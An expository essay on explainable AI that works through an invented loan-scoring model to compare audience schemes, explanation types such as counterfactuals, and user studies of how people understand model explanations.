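# Design goals for explainable AI: transparency for novices, visualisation for data experts and debugging for AI experts

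## What an explainable AI system is and whom it serves

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, define an explainable system as one that describes the reasoning behind its decisions and predictions. This definition covers both a music service that tells a listener why it recommended a song and a tool that shows an engineer which parts of an X-ray image contributed to a neural network's diagnosis. The engineer may want to see every layer of the network, while the listener has no use for that detail and may not want an explanation of every song.

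### Why complex models need explaining

A machine learning model often makes decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, based on patterns in past examples rather than a rule that a programmer wrote and can point to. A training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit those examples. A deep neural network can have millions of parameters, few of which mean anything on their own. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them by reading the parameters.

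Some lenders avoid the problem by using only small models, but they give up accuracy. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several models on 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, reached 0.734, while a neural network reached 0.792.

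The network also disadvantaged a marginalised group of applicants more than the logistic regression did. Alcarva measured this with the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the group's rate of favourable decisions by that of the comparison group. The ratio was 0.67 for the logistic regression, although that model used no sensitive attributes, and 0.58 for the network. An analyst can search the weights of a logistic regression for the inputs responsible, but the network has no comparable list. These data come from one lender and one preprint, but they show why a firm might choose the model that is harder to inspect, and why somebody would then need to inspect it.

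Explanation is one way to do so. Another is auditing, in which researchers feed a system made-up inputs or fake user accounts and look for patterns in the outputs, without needing to know how the system works inside. Mohseni and colleagues consider auditing valuable but too slow to cover large numbers of algorithms.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

The following model is invented. It decides on loans from three inputs:

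score = 0.6 + 0.8 × income − 1.2 × debt − 0.9 × district flag

Income and debt are in standard units, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The district flag is 1 for addresses in certain districts and 0 elsewhere. The lender approves every application with a score of 0 or more. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into an approval probability, so a score of 0 gives 0.5.

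Applicant A has an income of 0.5, a debt of 0.5 and a flag of 1. The score is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.5, which gives an approval probability of 0.38, and the lender refuses the loan.

This model is directly interpretable because the formula is its entire decision logic and a person can work through it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, require that the designer of such a model specify the decision logic explicitly and that its complexity stay within human scale. A decision tree with six branches is within that scale, but a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees, is not, even though each tree in it is readable.

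Suppose the lender now replaces the formula with a neural network. The network is too complex for the analyst to read directly, so she needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes. Mohseni and colleagues call these methods "ad-hoc explainers", though "post-hoc" is the more usual term. One common method makes many slightly altered copies of A's application, runs each through the network, and records the outputs. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those results. The weighted sum behaves roughly as the network does near A's application, and its weights serve as the explanation.

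A post-hoc method does not guarantee fidelity, or faithfulness, which is the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what the model does. The fitted sum might attribute A's refusal to debt when the network relied on the district. Mohseni and colleagues add that these methods generally describe why a model made a prediction but do not show how the model arrived at it. Directly interpretable models avoid both problems, and Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer them wherever they are feasible. However, these researchers know of no interpretable-by-design form of large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available for them.

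Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model, and a local explanation accounts for one output. In the loan model, the three weights are a global explanation because they hold for every applicant. They show, for instance, that a flagged address lowers the score as much as 0.75 units of extra debt would (0.9 / 1.2). The sum that produced A's −0.5 is a local explanation. The two distinctions are independent, since a post-hoc method can also be global, as when it approximates a whole neural network with a single readable decision tree. Mohseni and colleagues report that researchers consider local explanations less overwhelming for novices and well suited to checking odd cases. They also note that people can form a picture of a whole model from a set of single cases.

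### Six questions an explanation can answer

Moshkovitz and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as an explanation. A practical way around this is to treat an explanation as an answer to a question and to list the questions people ask. Mohseni and colleagues list six such questions.

The question *How does the model work?* has a global answer. For the loan model, it could be the formula itself or the boundary it defines. An applicant with average income and an unflagged address gets the loan if their debt is at most 0.5. With a flagged address, the same applicant needs a debt of −0.25 or lower, which is below average.

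A feature attribution is the usual answer to the question "Why did the model produce this output?" It scores how much each input contributed. A's output started from the constant 0.6. Income raised it by 0.4, debt lowered it by 0.6, and the district flag lowered it most, by 0.9.

*Why not another output?* Here the person has a different result in mind and wants to know what prevented it. Suppose a colleague of A has the same income and debt but lives in an unflagged district, and got the loan with a score of 0.4. Only the flag on A's district explains why the colleague got the loan and A did not. Debt lowered both scores by 0.6, so it explains none of the difference.

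Researchers disagree about which techniques help answer this third question. Mohseni and colleagues count feature attribution as a technique for both "why" and "why not". Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, match attribution for a single prediction to "why" alone and leave "why not" to other methods, such as those that point to a contrasting feature or case. The example of A and the colleague supports Liao, Gruen and Miller's stricter matching, because a list of contributions answers "why not" only after somebody has subtracted one list from another.

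*What if the input were different?* The person proposes a change and the system computes the result. If A's income rose from 0.5 to 1.0, the score would be −0.1, which is still a refusal.

*How could the result be changed?* Here the person specifies a result, and the system looks for a change that would produce it. The answer is called a counterfactual explanation. For example, A could get the loan if debt fell from 0.5 to 0.08, or if income rose to 1.125, with everything else unchanged. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe counterfactual explanations as a rare case of a well-defined objective, because a designer can define the smallest sufficient change mathematically. They also warn that a counterfactual can be faithful to the model but useless if it depends on changing something like the person's age. A would also get the loan without the district flag, but removing it would mean moving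 house.

*What else is similar?* The system shows cases from the training data that resemble the present one and led to the same or a similar output. For A, it might show an earlier applicant with an income of 0.4, a debt of 0.6 and a flagged address, whose score was −0.7. Such examples are popular and easy to produce, but Mohseni and colleagues caution that they can mislead when the training data are unevenly distributed. If the lender had few past applicants from A's district, the most similar cases might not be very similar to A's.

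Other studies sort users' questions into categories different from these six. Lim and Dey had earlier crowdsourced user questions about software that reacts to its surroundings, and their categories included how, why, why not and what if. Liao and colleagues built on these in a study with 20 design practitioners at IBM to produce nine categories. They added "how to still be this", which asks how far an input could change without altering the result, and questions about a model's training data, output and performance. The nine include no separate category for similar cases; Liao and colleagues put questions about examples under other categories, such as "how to still be this". *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later turned the approach into a design procedure in which users' questions determine the choice of technique.

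### Three research fields and eight goals

Researchers in three fields of computer science do most of this work. Those in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, examine whether ordinary users understand and trust an explanation, usually by testing it with them. Visual analytics researchers combine computation with interactive graphics to build tools that help data scientists and specialists in other domains analyse data and models. They often evaluate these tools through case studies with such experts. Machine learning researchers design the models and the methods that explain them, and tend to evaluate explanations with computed measures.

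The last field leans towards methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own reading in 88% of a sample of only 25, but errors of that size are far too small to close the gap.

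Mohseni (2020) argues in his doctoral dissertation, *A Multidisciplinary Design and Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, that this mismatch of objectives may slow progress towards complete explainable systems. In their survey, Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan tried to bring the fields into one scheme. They began with 40 papers from the three fields and coded each for ten attributes, including the intended user, the design goal and the method of evaluation. They then added 80 papers through citations and keyword searches, and another 80 from conferences and journals to balance the categories. These batches total 200 papers, though the survey reports 226. Because of the balancing, the number of papers under a goal is a poor guide to how much attention researchers give it.

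The scheme has three user groups. AI novices use AI products or are affected by the decisions of AI systems, and have little or no knowledge of machine learning. Data experts are data scientists and domain experts, such as doctors or security analysts, who use machine learning for analysis or decisions but do not design its algorithms. AI experts are scientists and engineers who design machine learning models or the techniques for interpreting them. HCI mainly serves the novices, visual analytics the data experts, and machine learning research the AI experts. Mohseni and colleagues assign eight design goals to these groups. A design goal is what an explanation is meant to achieve for its audience.

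| User group | Design goal | What the explanation should make possible |
|---|---|---|
| AI novices | Algorithmic transparency | Understanding how the system works |
| AI novices | User trust and reliance | Judging how reliable the system is, and relying on it accordingly |
| AI novices | Bias mitigation | Checking whether the system's decisions are biased |
| AI novices | Privacy awareness | Seeing which personal data the system uses |
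| Data experts | Model visualisation and inspection | Examining a model's uncertainty, biases and failures |
| Data experts | Model tuning and selection | Adjusting a model to one's own data, and choosing between models |
| AI experts | Model interpretability | Gaining insight into how a model learns patterns from data |
| AI experts | Model debugging | Finding flaws in a model's design or training, and improving it |

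Mohseni and colleagues separate the groups in the table "primarily for organizational convenience", and the goals are not exclusive to the groups under which they appear. An engineer may also look for bias, and a novice may want to know how a model works for the same reasons as a scientist. Mohseni and colleagues argue that even when two groups share a goal, it calls for different research objectives, design methods and implementation paths. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides the audience differently, into developers, validators, operators and subjects.

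Recent evidence supports the caveat. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners what the explanations in a recent project were for, and allowed several answers. Of the respondents, 58.8% chose understanding patterns in data, the same share chose enhancing trust, and 52.9% chose debugging. Those shares add up to far more than 100%, so some projects must have had goals from different groups in the table. Only 8.8% chose compliance with regulations. The sample is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part.

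### The applicant, the analyst and the engineer

The loan model has an audience of each kind. Applicant A is the AI novice, and wants to know why the lender refused the loan, what would change the decision, whether the refusal was fair, and which personal data the model used. A may not know that their address affected the decision.

In the European Union, people in A's position already have a legal right to some of this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case from Austria in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that the person must be able to understand which of their data the assessment used, and how. Handing over the algorithm does not satisfy that duty, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. Telling the person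 how far different data would have led to a different result may be appropriate. A's lender would therefore probably fall short if it sent out only the formula, even though the formula describes the model completely and faithfully. The counterfactual about debt and income comes closer to meeting the duty.

The EU's AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to "clear and meaningful explanations", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 86* summary. Credit assessment of individuals is classed as high-risk. The Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need such a right because they cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without learning why it went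 against them.

The credit analyst is the data expert. She knows lending and works with the model's scores every day, but she did not design the model. She is more interested in the pattern across thousands of applications than in one refusal. She wants to know which kinds of applicant the model gets wrong, how much weight it puts on district compared with debt, and whether another model, or a cut-off other than 0, would suit the lender's customers better.

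The engineer is the AI expert, who built and trained the model and already has the formula. But the formula doesn't show why training produced a weight of −0.9 for the district flag. People in those districts may really have defaulted more often at the same income and debt. Or the past records may be faulty, or the flag may stand in for something the model was never supposed to use. Each cause needs a different repair, so the engineer has to find the cause before changing anything.

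## How audiences are told apart

The engineer, the analyst and applicant A differ in what they know and in what they need to find out. Their knowledge limits the form an explanation can take. The engineer, for example, can work with a table of network weights, but A cannot. Their needs determine the explanation's content. Suppose the lender also refuses a neighbour of A's who trains neural networks for a living. The neighbour can follow a far more technical answer than A can, but still wants to know why the application failed and what would change the result.

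Identifying the user is helpful only if it leads to a judgement about what the explanation must do. Most published schemes base this judgement on a single fact about users, usually their expertise or role.

### Sorting by expertise

Mohseni and colleagues sort people into three groups by expertise, and the eight design goals depend on the group. Hohman and colleagues' review of visual tools similarly divides people into model developers and builders, model users, and non-experts. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) describes Hohman's groups as points on a roughly linear scale of machine learning expertise. Mohseni's data experts are hard to place on such a scale, because a doctor can know a great deal about medicine and almost nothing about training a model.

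It is easy to ask people about their expertise, and the answer is a fair guide to which terms an explanation can use, but a weaker guide to what they need from it. The data experts include both a data scientist who could retrain the lender's model and the credit analyst, who could not. A chart of how accuracy changes with a training setting is useful to the data scientist but not to the analyst.

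### Sorting by role

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, start from what a person does with the system. They distinguish six roles, and one of their own examples is a loan application:

- Creators own or build the system. They may be the lender and its developers, or an outside firm.
- Operators put data into the system and receive its output. These are the staff who deal with customers.
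- Executors make the decisions that the output informs. Tomsett and colleagues put the lender's senior staff here, because they set the rules that customer-facing staff apply.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom the decision affects, here the applicant.
- Data-subjects are people whose personal data went into training, such as earlier applicants.
- Examiners audit or investigate the system. Here they are the regulator and the financial ombudsman.

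Each role has its own goals, and some of them conflict. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, while the lender may worry that applicants who understand the system too well will game it. Tomsett and colleagues also distinguish explanations of outputs from transparency, meaning information about the system's inner workings and training data. An earlier applicant whose records went into the training set never sees an output, so only transparency helps that person. A senior manager who sets lending rules but never runs the model needs explanations and gains little from transparency.

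The boundaries between audiences are not always clear. In a medical example, Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the doctor or the patient was the executor, and listed both.

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) derives three roles from interviews with 22 people at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. Builders design, test and deploy models. Breakers know the domain well enough to check that a model behaves as it should, but may lack professional knowledge of machine learning. They include domain experts, product managers and auditors. Consumers are the end users of a model's output, such as physicians, or bank representatives who handle loan requests.

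The interviews also show how these people depend on one another. In finance, before any model existed, builders asked business analysts which inputs made sense. Some builders worked with auditors on a document that explained each input and why its use posed no legal risk. The head of AI at one bank said representatives need a reason to give customers who are refused a loan. Representatives also want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations that show how a refused application could succeed.

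More than half of the interviewees described discussions with other groups of this kind. Many said that persuading colleagues to trust a model was often the priority in their interpretability work. An explanation given inside a company therefore often has to still make sense when someone passes it on, as when a representative repeats it to an applicant.

The researchers recruited their 22 interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and 17 of them were data scientists or machine learning engineers. The study's information about breakers and consumers therefore comes mostly from builders.

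### What the auditor needs

Suresh and colleagues object that expertise and role labels don't separate what people know from what they need. Role schemes associate detailed explanations of individual cases and features with creators, who are also the people most likely to understand machine learning. An auditor without a developer's training may want the same level of detail.

An auditor of the loan model would need little training to make such a request. Suppose she suspects that the district flag is unfair and wants to see every refusal that depended on it. The flag lowers a score by 0.9 and the cut-off is 0, so these are the flagged applications with scores from −0.9 up to just below 0, including A's at −0.5. If the lender has moved to a neural network, she can run each refused application again with the flag set to 0 and list those that now succeed. Either way, she needs results for single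 cases, as an engineer would, but she does not need to know how the training procedure arrived at the weights.

Both role schemes include the auditor, as an examiner in Tomsett and colleagues' scheme and as a breaker in Hong and colleagues'. The objection is therefore mainly that the schemes miss combinations of knowledge and need, rather than people. A team that designs its single-case views for creators will probably use creators' vocabulary, which an auditor who needs the same view may not understand.

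Suresh and colleagues point out that the label "consumer" could cover both a doctor and a patient, who need different explanations of the same diagnosis. However, Hong and colleagues give only professionals as examples of consumers, often employees of the company that built the model, so on a strict reading the patient fits none of their roles.

Expertise scales also miss relevant knowledge gained in other areas. Suresh and colleagues cite a study of medical practitioners who wanted a primer on AI. A scale of machine learning knowledge would put these practitioners near the bottom, but their experience with other clinical technologies had taught them to expect imperfect output from the model, and they could propose test cases for it. A person's needs can also change while their role stays the same. An analyst who has used a model for two years will ask different questions from one in her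 first week.

### Describing knowledge and needs separately

Suresh and colleagues instead describe each person separately by knowledge and by need. They distinguish three types of knowledge. Formal knowledge is textbook theory, instrumental knowledge is skill in applying that theory with tools, and personal knowledge comes from lived experience. Each type can concern machine learning, the data domain (here lending) or the milieu, the physical and social setting in which people encounter the system.

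The engineer has formal and instrumental knowledge of machine learning, and the analyst has the same two types of knowledge about lending. A may have neither type, but may know from experience what it is like to live in a redlined district, one that lenders avoid. This personal knowledge of the milieu is directly relevant to whether the district flag is fair.

Suresh and colleagues divide needs into three levels. Understanding and trust are long-term goals, which they do not expect people to reach directly. Below these are seven shorter-term objectives. To test the framework, they looked for these objectives in 58 papers on interpretability. The last column of the table applies the objectives to the loan example.

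| Objective | Papers, of 58 | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Debug or improve the model | 21 | Engineer, analyst |
| Justify an action that the model influenced | 21 | Analyst, bank representative |
| Comply with standards or regulations | 17 | Auditor, engineer |
| Decide how to act on the output | 13 | Analyst, applicant |
| Learn about the domain | 10 | Analyst |
| Contest a decision | 7 | Applicant, applicant's lawyer |
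| Understand how one's data are used | 6 | Applicant, earlier applicants |

People meet an objective by carrying out tasks, of which Suresh and colleagues list five:

- judging whether a single prediction is reliable
- detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour
- finding out what information the model uses
- finding out how different factors influence the output
- learning the model's strengths and limitations

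One task can serve several objectives. The choice of technique comes last, because a technique is only a way of carrying out a task.

A's case shows why this order matters. If A wants to contest the refusal, the task is to detect discriminatory behaviour, and a counterfactual explanation can help by showing that A would have got the loan without the district flag. If A wants to succeed next year, the useful counterfactual is about income or debt. A's knowledge and role and the technique are the same in both cases, but A needs a different explanation in each. A scheme that goes straight from the type of person to the explanation cannot capture this difference.

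Suresh and colleagues consider a mortgage applicant in a redlined neighbourhood who wants to contest a refusal. A counterfactual explanation that a higher income would have secured the loan puts the burden of change on the applicant, and they argue that this helps to uphold existing hierarchies. Evidence that the model behaves in a discriminatory or arbitrary way might give the applicant much stronger grounds for a challenge.

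The table suggests that researchers write less about applicants' objectives than about those of engineers and analysts. Suresh and colleagues also found that papers on the last two objectives mostly gave legal reasons for them and did little to develop methods. The counts measure the gap only roughly, because the sample left out papers that introduced a technique without discussing its users.

Suresh and colleagues claim too much when they write that earlier surveys, including the one by Mohseni and colleagues, did not identify the wish to understand how one's data are used. Privacy awareness is one of Mohseni's eight goals, and Suresh and colleagues' own coding cites Mohseni's survey under this objective. Fitting 58 papers into the framework was also an easy test, because a category like personal knowledge of the milieu covers almost any everyday experience. Suresh and colleagues accept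 that their broadest categories may eventually need splitting.

### The lender's people under each scheme

| Scheme | Applicant A | Credit analyst | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohseni and colleagues | AI novice | Data expert | AI expert |
| Hohman and colleagues | Non-expert | Model user | Model developer or builder |
| Tomsett and colleagues | Decision-subject | Operator or executor | Creator |
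| Hong and colleagues | No role | Breaker or consumer | Builder |
| Suresh and colleagues | Personal knowledge of the milieu; wants to contest the decision or act on it | Formal and instrumental knowledge of lending; wants to improve the model and act on its output | Formal and instrumental knowledge of machine learning; wants to improve the model |
| *Beyond Technocratic XAI* | Subject | Operator | Developer |

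The engineer is classified much the same way in every row, but the analyst's classification changes. She is an operator when she reads a score and passes it on, an executor when she sets the cut-off, and a breaker when she looks for the kinds of applicant that the model gets wrong. She might do all three in a day. The first requires a display of the contributions to one score, the second a display of approvals and defaults at each cut-off, and the third a display of errors by group, so the label "data expert" does not help a designer choose among them.

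Hong and colleagues' scheme treats the bank representative as the consumer and leaves out Applicant A, so a team that used only this scheme might never write an explanation for A. Tomsett and colleagues include A, who would also become a data-subject if the lender trained its next model on the application. Only Suresh and colleagues' row shows that the analyst and the engineer share an objective, so one analysis of the model's errors could serve both if the team presented it in two vocabularies.

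As a compromise, *Beyond Technocratic XAI* gives each of its four groups a goal and separate ratings for domain and technical knowledge. It warns that professional titles can create false dichotomies, since developers, theorists and data scientists may all want to understand the model better. Developers rate low on domain knowledge and high on technical knowledge, and operators the reverse. Validators, who include auditors, rate medium on both, and subjects rate low on both.

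This gives the auditor a suitable group, but each group still has one fixed combination. A retired loan officer whose application is rejected is a subject who knows a lot about lending, while A's neighbour is one who knows a lot about neural networks. The paper presents the groups as guidance and allows for one person belonging to several.

Coarse groups are easier to design for. Suresh and colleagues combine three types of knowledge with three contexts to make nine categories. Pairing these with seven objectives gives 63 combinations, even before a team allows for people with several types of knowledge, and no lender will design an explanation for each. Tomsett and colleagues argue that roles help a system's owner see which needs exist, which conflict and where to direct development effort. For example, a lender that can develop only one new explanation this year can use roles to decide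 that refused applicants come first.

That is a sound use of coarse labels, but the team then needs the finer vocabulary to describe what those applicants know and what their objectives are. The finer vocabulary also helps when the team recruits people for a test. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors because they share formal knowledge of medicine. But a study of loan explanations may mislead if its participants' experience is unlike that of real applicants.

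### Whether audiences differ in experiments

The schemes are useful only if different kinds of people respond differently to explanations. *Sensible AI* (2022) summarises earlier research which found that experience with machine learning gives people expectations that can lead them to overuse or underuse explanations, and that the demands of a job or task affect how much of an explanation they take in. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) proposed testing for such differences by showing two groups the same explanations, after a case study in which people familiar with the technical side of computing seemed to differ from others in their confidence and in how understandable they found the explanations.

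Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, ran an experiment with two groups, one with a background in AI and one without. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them. Two used ordinary language, one to give reasons for its actions and the other only to describe them. The third showed the numbers that determined its choices.

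Those numbers were Q-values, learned estimates of how good each action is in a given situation. The robot takes the action with the highest value. If going left had a value of 0.42 and going right 0.61 (invented figures), the robot would go right. Such a display shows exactly what the robot based its decision on, but a viewer would not learn from it that a boulder was coming from the left.

Every participant saw all three robots, ranked them and explained the ranking in writing. The researchers compared the groups on five perceptions: confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether the robot deserved a second chance. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, though for different reasons, and the group with an AI background was more inclined to do so. Each group also found the explanations useful in ways that went beyond their intended use.

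The result suggests that technical knowledge does not protect people from a poor explanation. But Ehsan and colleagues could not assign an AI background at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The five ratings measure how participants saw the robots, not whether they could predict the next move. An ethnographic study that the researchers cite found a similar split in a workplace, where business analysts used a model's accuracy score to judge its overall performance, while data scientists used it to consider the types of error behind it.

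*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested whether finer differences between people matter. The study recruited 149 people online, without requiring any knowledge of AI, and gave them 20 minutes to check up to 100 internet comments that a classifier had labelled toxic or non-toxic. With each comment, participants saw the ten words that mattered most to the prediction and their weights. In one comment complaining that nobody may say "bastard" any more, that word had a weight of 0.829, and the next highest weight was 0.030.

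The researchers then tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted four outcomes: engagement, trust, self-rated understanding and actual understanding. They measured actual understanding with 12 questions worth up to 15 points. In the main analyses, only actual understanding had reliable predictors: age and openness to new ideas. In the first analysis, scores were about 0.65 points lower for each additional ten years of age. Age and the five traits together explained about 11% of the variation in scores. People who were more open to new ideas also scored slightly lower, but the researchers suspect a measurement error, because their short questionnaire measures openness less reliably than other traits.

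Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that designers should concentrate on larger groups such as data scientists, domain experts and regulators. Their study only partly supports using such coarse groups, because participants rated their experience with AI at 3.15 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and nobody gave a rating above 6. It gives some reason to treat lay people as one audience for this kind of explanation, but it cannot show how experts differ from them.

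Neither experiment can show whether knowledge or need matters more to the design, because participants' backgrounds varied but their task did not. Everyone in Ehsan and colleagues' study judged the same robots, and everyone in Nimmo and colleagues' study checked the same comments. A fuller test would also vary the objective, for instance by asking some participants to contest a decision and others to improve the model.

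A newer experiment did find a difference by experience. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts from five explanation methods, across seven decision scenarios. Some charts came with an explanation written by a language model that can read images. On five-point scales, the text raised self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and self-rated trust by 0.26. The gain was largest for participants with the least previous exposure to explainable AI. This fits the view that an explanation's form should depend on what its audience knows, since people who can already read such charts probably gain less from a description.

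Self-rated understanding may be a poor guide to what people learned, though. In Nimmo and colleagues' data, how well people thought they understood the system had almost no correlation (0.014) with how well they answered questions about it. The least experienced participants in Truss and colleagues' study may have understood the charts better with the text, or may only have felt that they did.

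## Algorithmic transparency for people without AI training

Algorithmic transparency is the goal of helping people without AI training understand how a system reaches its outputs. Publishing the algorithm does not achieve this, because Applicant A could read the lender's whole formula and still not know how many euros a debt of 0.5 standard units is. HCI researchers therefore start by finding out what users ask, then choose which question to answer, the wording and the amount of detail. Next, they build a prototype and test whether people understand the system better and make better decisions with it. If the results are poor, they return to an earlier step.

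### From users' questions to a draft

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, took this kind of approach for a tool that detects fake product reviews. They first interviewed ten people, who thought aloud while judging genuine and fake reviews. The interviewees looked for details of real use, a coherent story, believable emotion and signs of the reviewer's motives. Existing tools mostly highlight the words that influenced the classifier, which helps little here because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary. The interviews showed that these highlights don't match what people look for, although all ten interviewees had university degrees and may have missed cues that other shoppers use.

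The researchers then wrote the interviewees' cues into instructions for a language model, which classified each review and explained the result using those cues. They did not ask it to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. Naveed and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that fidelity to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient to help people make sense of an output.

That position is hard to accept for a loan. Suppose most refused applicants expect debt to be the reason. A letter about debt would make sense to them even if the network had relied on the district. Interviews can help designers choose which of the true reasons to mention and how to word them, but they cannot show what those reasons were. The same doubt applies to the reasoning a chatbot displays with its answer.

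The question an explanation should answer depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant faces one decision with serious consequences, and will probably ask why the lender refused and what would change the result. A news reader receives a stream of recommendations, few of which matter individually. *Know your algorithm*, an article on the right to explanation in news personalisation, recommends telling readers how the algorithm affects their news diet and what part editorial values play in it. It finds that explanations of individual decisions, including counterfactual explanations, face practical and normative barriers in that setting.

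The next step is to decide on wording and detail. Five requirements follow from the reader's situation.

| Requirement | Why a novice needs it | In A's refusal letter |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | Reading takes time that the person may not want to spend | A few sentences |
| Selection | A full account can bury the answer to the person's question | The inputs that decided this case |
| Plain language | The person does not know the model's terms or units | Euros instead of standard units |
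| Availability on demand | Some people want more detail than others | A link to a page on how each input counts |
| Something to act on | An explanation has little use if nothing can follow from it | A debt level that A could reach, and a way to appeal |

Earlier research supports the last requirement. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which people with no direct control over a system's reasoning had very little interest in any type of explanation.

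The team also has to decide where the prototype shows the explanation. *Behind the Feed* (2026) classifies social media companies' user-facing transparency cues by placement, interaction cost, specificity and agency. The same properties apply to the loan explanation. The lender could put its reasons in the letter or three clicks away, describe A's case or lending in general, and include or omit an appeal form. By design, the taxonomy does not cover whether a cue is faithful, so the team has to check that separately.

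Finally, the team tests the draft, preferably with questions that have right answers. Nimmo and colleagues found almost no correlation between perceived and actual understanding, which suggests that self-ratings are unreliable. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on the system, apparently because trying to use what they had learned showed them how little it was.

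### Counterfactual explanations and what they leave out

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a designer has to define exactly what counts as the smallest change that flips the outcome. For the loan model, the task is to find an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to A's application x and has a score of at least 0:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 0

A's score is −0.5, so it has to rise by 0.5. Each unit of debt subtracts 1.2, so debt alone would have to fall by 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.417, from 0.5 to about 0.08. Each unit of income adds 0.8, so income alone would have to rise by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, to 1.125. A could also change both.

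| Change | New income | New debt | Straight-line distance | Sum of the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt only | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| Income only | 1.125 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Both | 0.692 | 0.212 | 0.347 | 0.481 |

Which change is smallest depends on how the designer measures distance. The combined change is smallest in straight-line distance, but reducing debt alone is smallest if the designer adds up the separate changes. Neither measure captures how hard a change would be for A, who may find it much easier to pay off a debt than to get a raise.

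Suppose the average applicant earns €30,000 and owes €12,000, and one standard unit is €8,000 of income or €6,000 of debt. A then earns €34,000 and owes €15,000. The lender could write in plain language: "We would have approved your loan if your debts had been €12,500 or less, with everything else unchanged."

The sentence is short and true, and the applicant can act on it. But it leaves out the district flag, which lowered A's score more than debt did. An applicant with A's income in an unflagged district could owe up to €17,000, which is €2,000 more than A owes, and still get the loan. The sentence presents the refusal as a problem with A's debts, although the model would have approved A with the same debts in an unflagged district.

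The optimisation does not correct this omission. A designer would normally exclude the address from the search because A cannot easily change it, so the search never produces the counterfactual A would need to contest the refusal. The lender can add this counterfactual in one sentence: "We would have approved an application with the same income and debts from a district that is not on our list."

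A test could ask whether the lender would approve someone with A's income and district who owes €13,500. It would not, because the score is still −0.2, and A can work this out from the first sentence alone. The test could also ask whether the lender would approve someone with A's income and debts in an unflagged district. It would, with a score of 0.4, but A needs the second sentence to know this. A test with only the first question would not detect what the incomplete letter leaves out.

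Applicants may not notice the omission on their own. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) reports a field experiment with a technology firm and several online experiments that compared mechanistic explanations, which describe how an algorithm decides, with teleological explanations, which describe the purpose it serves. Participants saw the teleological explanations as fair even when an algorithm with a fair goal used an unfair mechanism. A letter stating that the lender wants to protect customers from debts they cannot repay might therefore satisfy A without mentioning the district.

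### How much detail people can use

The sentence about debt has to be short, but its shortness also makes it misleading. Experiments on novices' understanding give some idea of how much detail people can use.

Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, ran an early controlled study with more than 200 participants. They showed people examples of a system's behaviour with different automatically generated explanations, then tested their understanding. Explanations of why the system behaved as it did led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. Explanations of why it did not behave in another way led to lower understanding, though participants still performed adequately. The result gives designers a reason to start with "why" explanations, although a "why not" explanation can include information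 missing from a "why" explanation that gives only some of the reasons.

Kulesza and colleagues distinguished soundness from completeness, which designers often treat as one property. Soundness is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. The letter about A's debts is sound but incomplete. A letter that described the network as a single invented rule would be unsound, however much of the system it covered.

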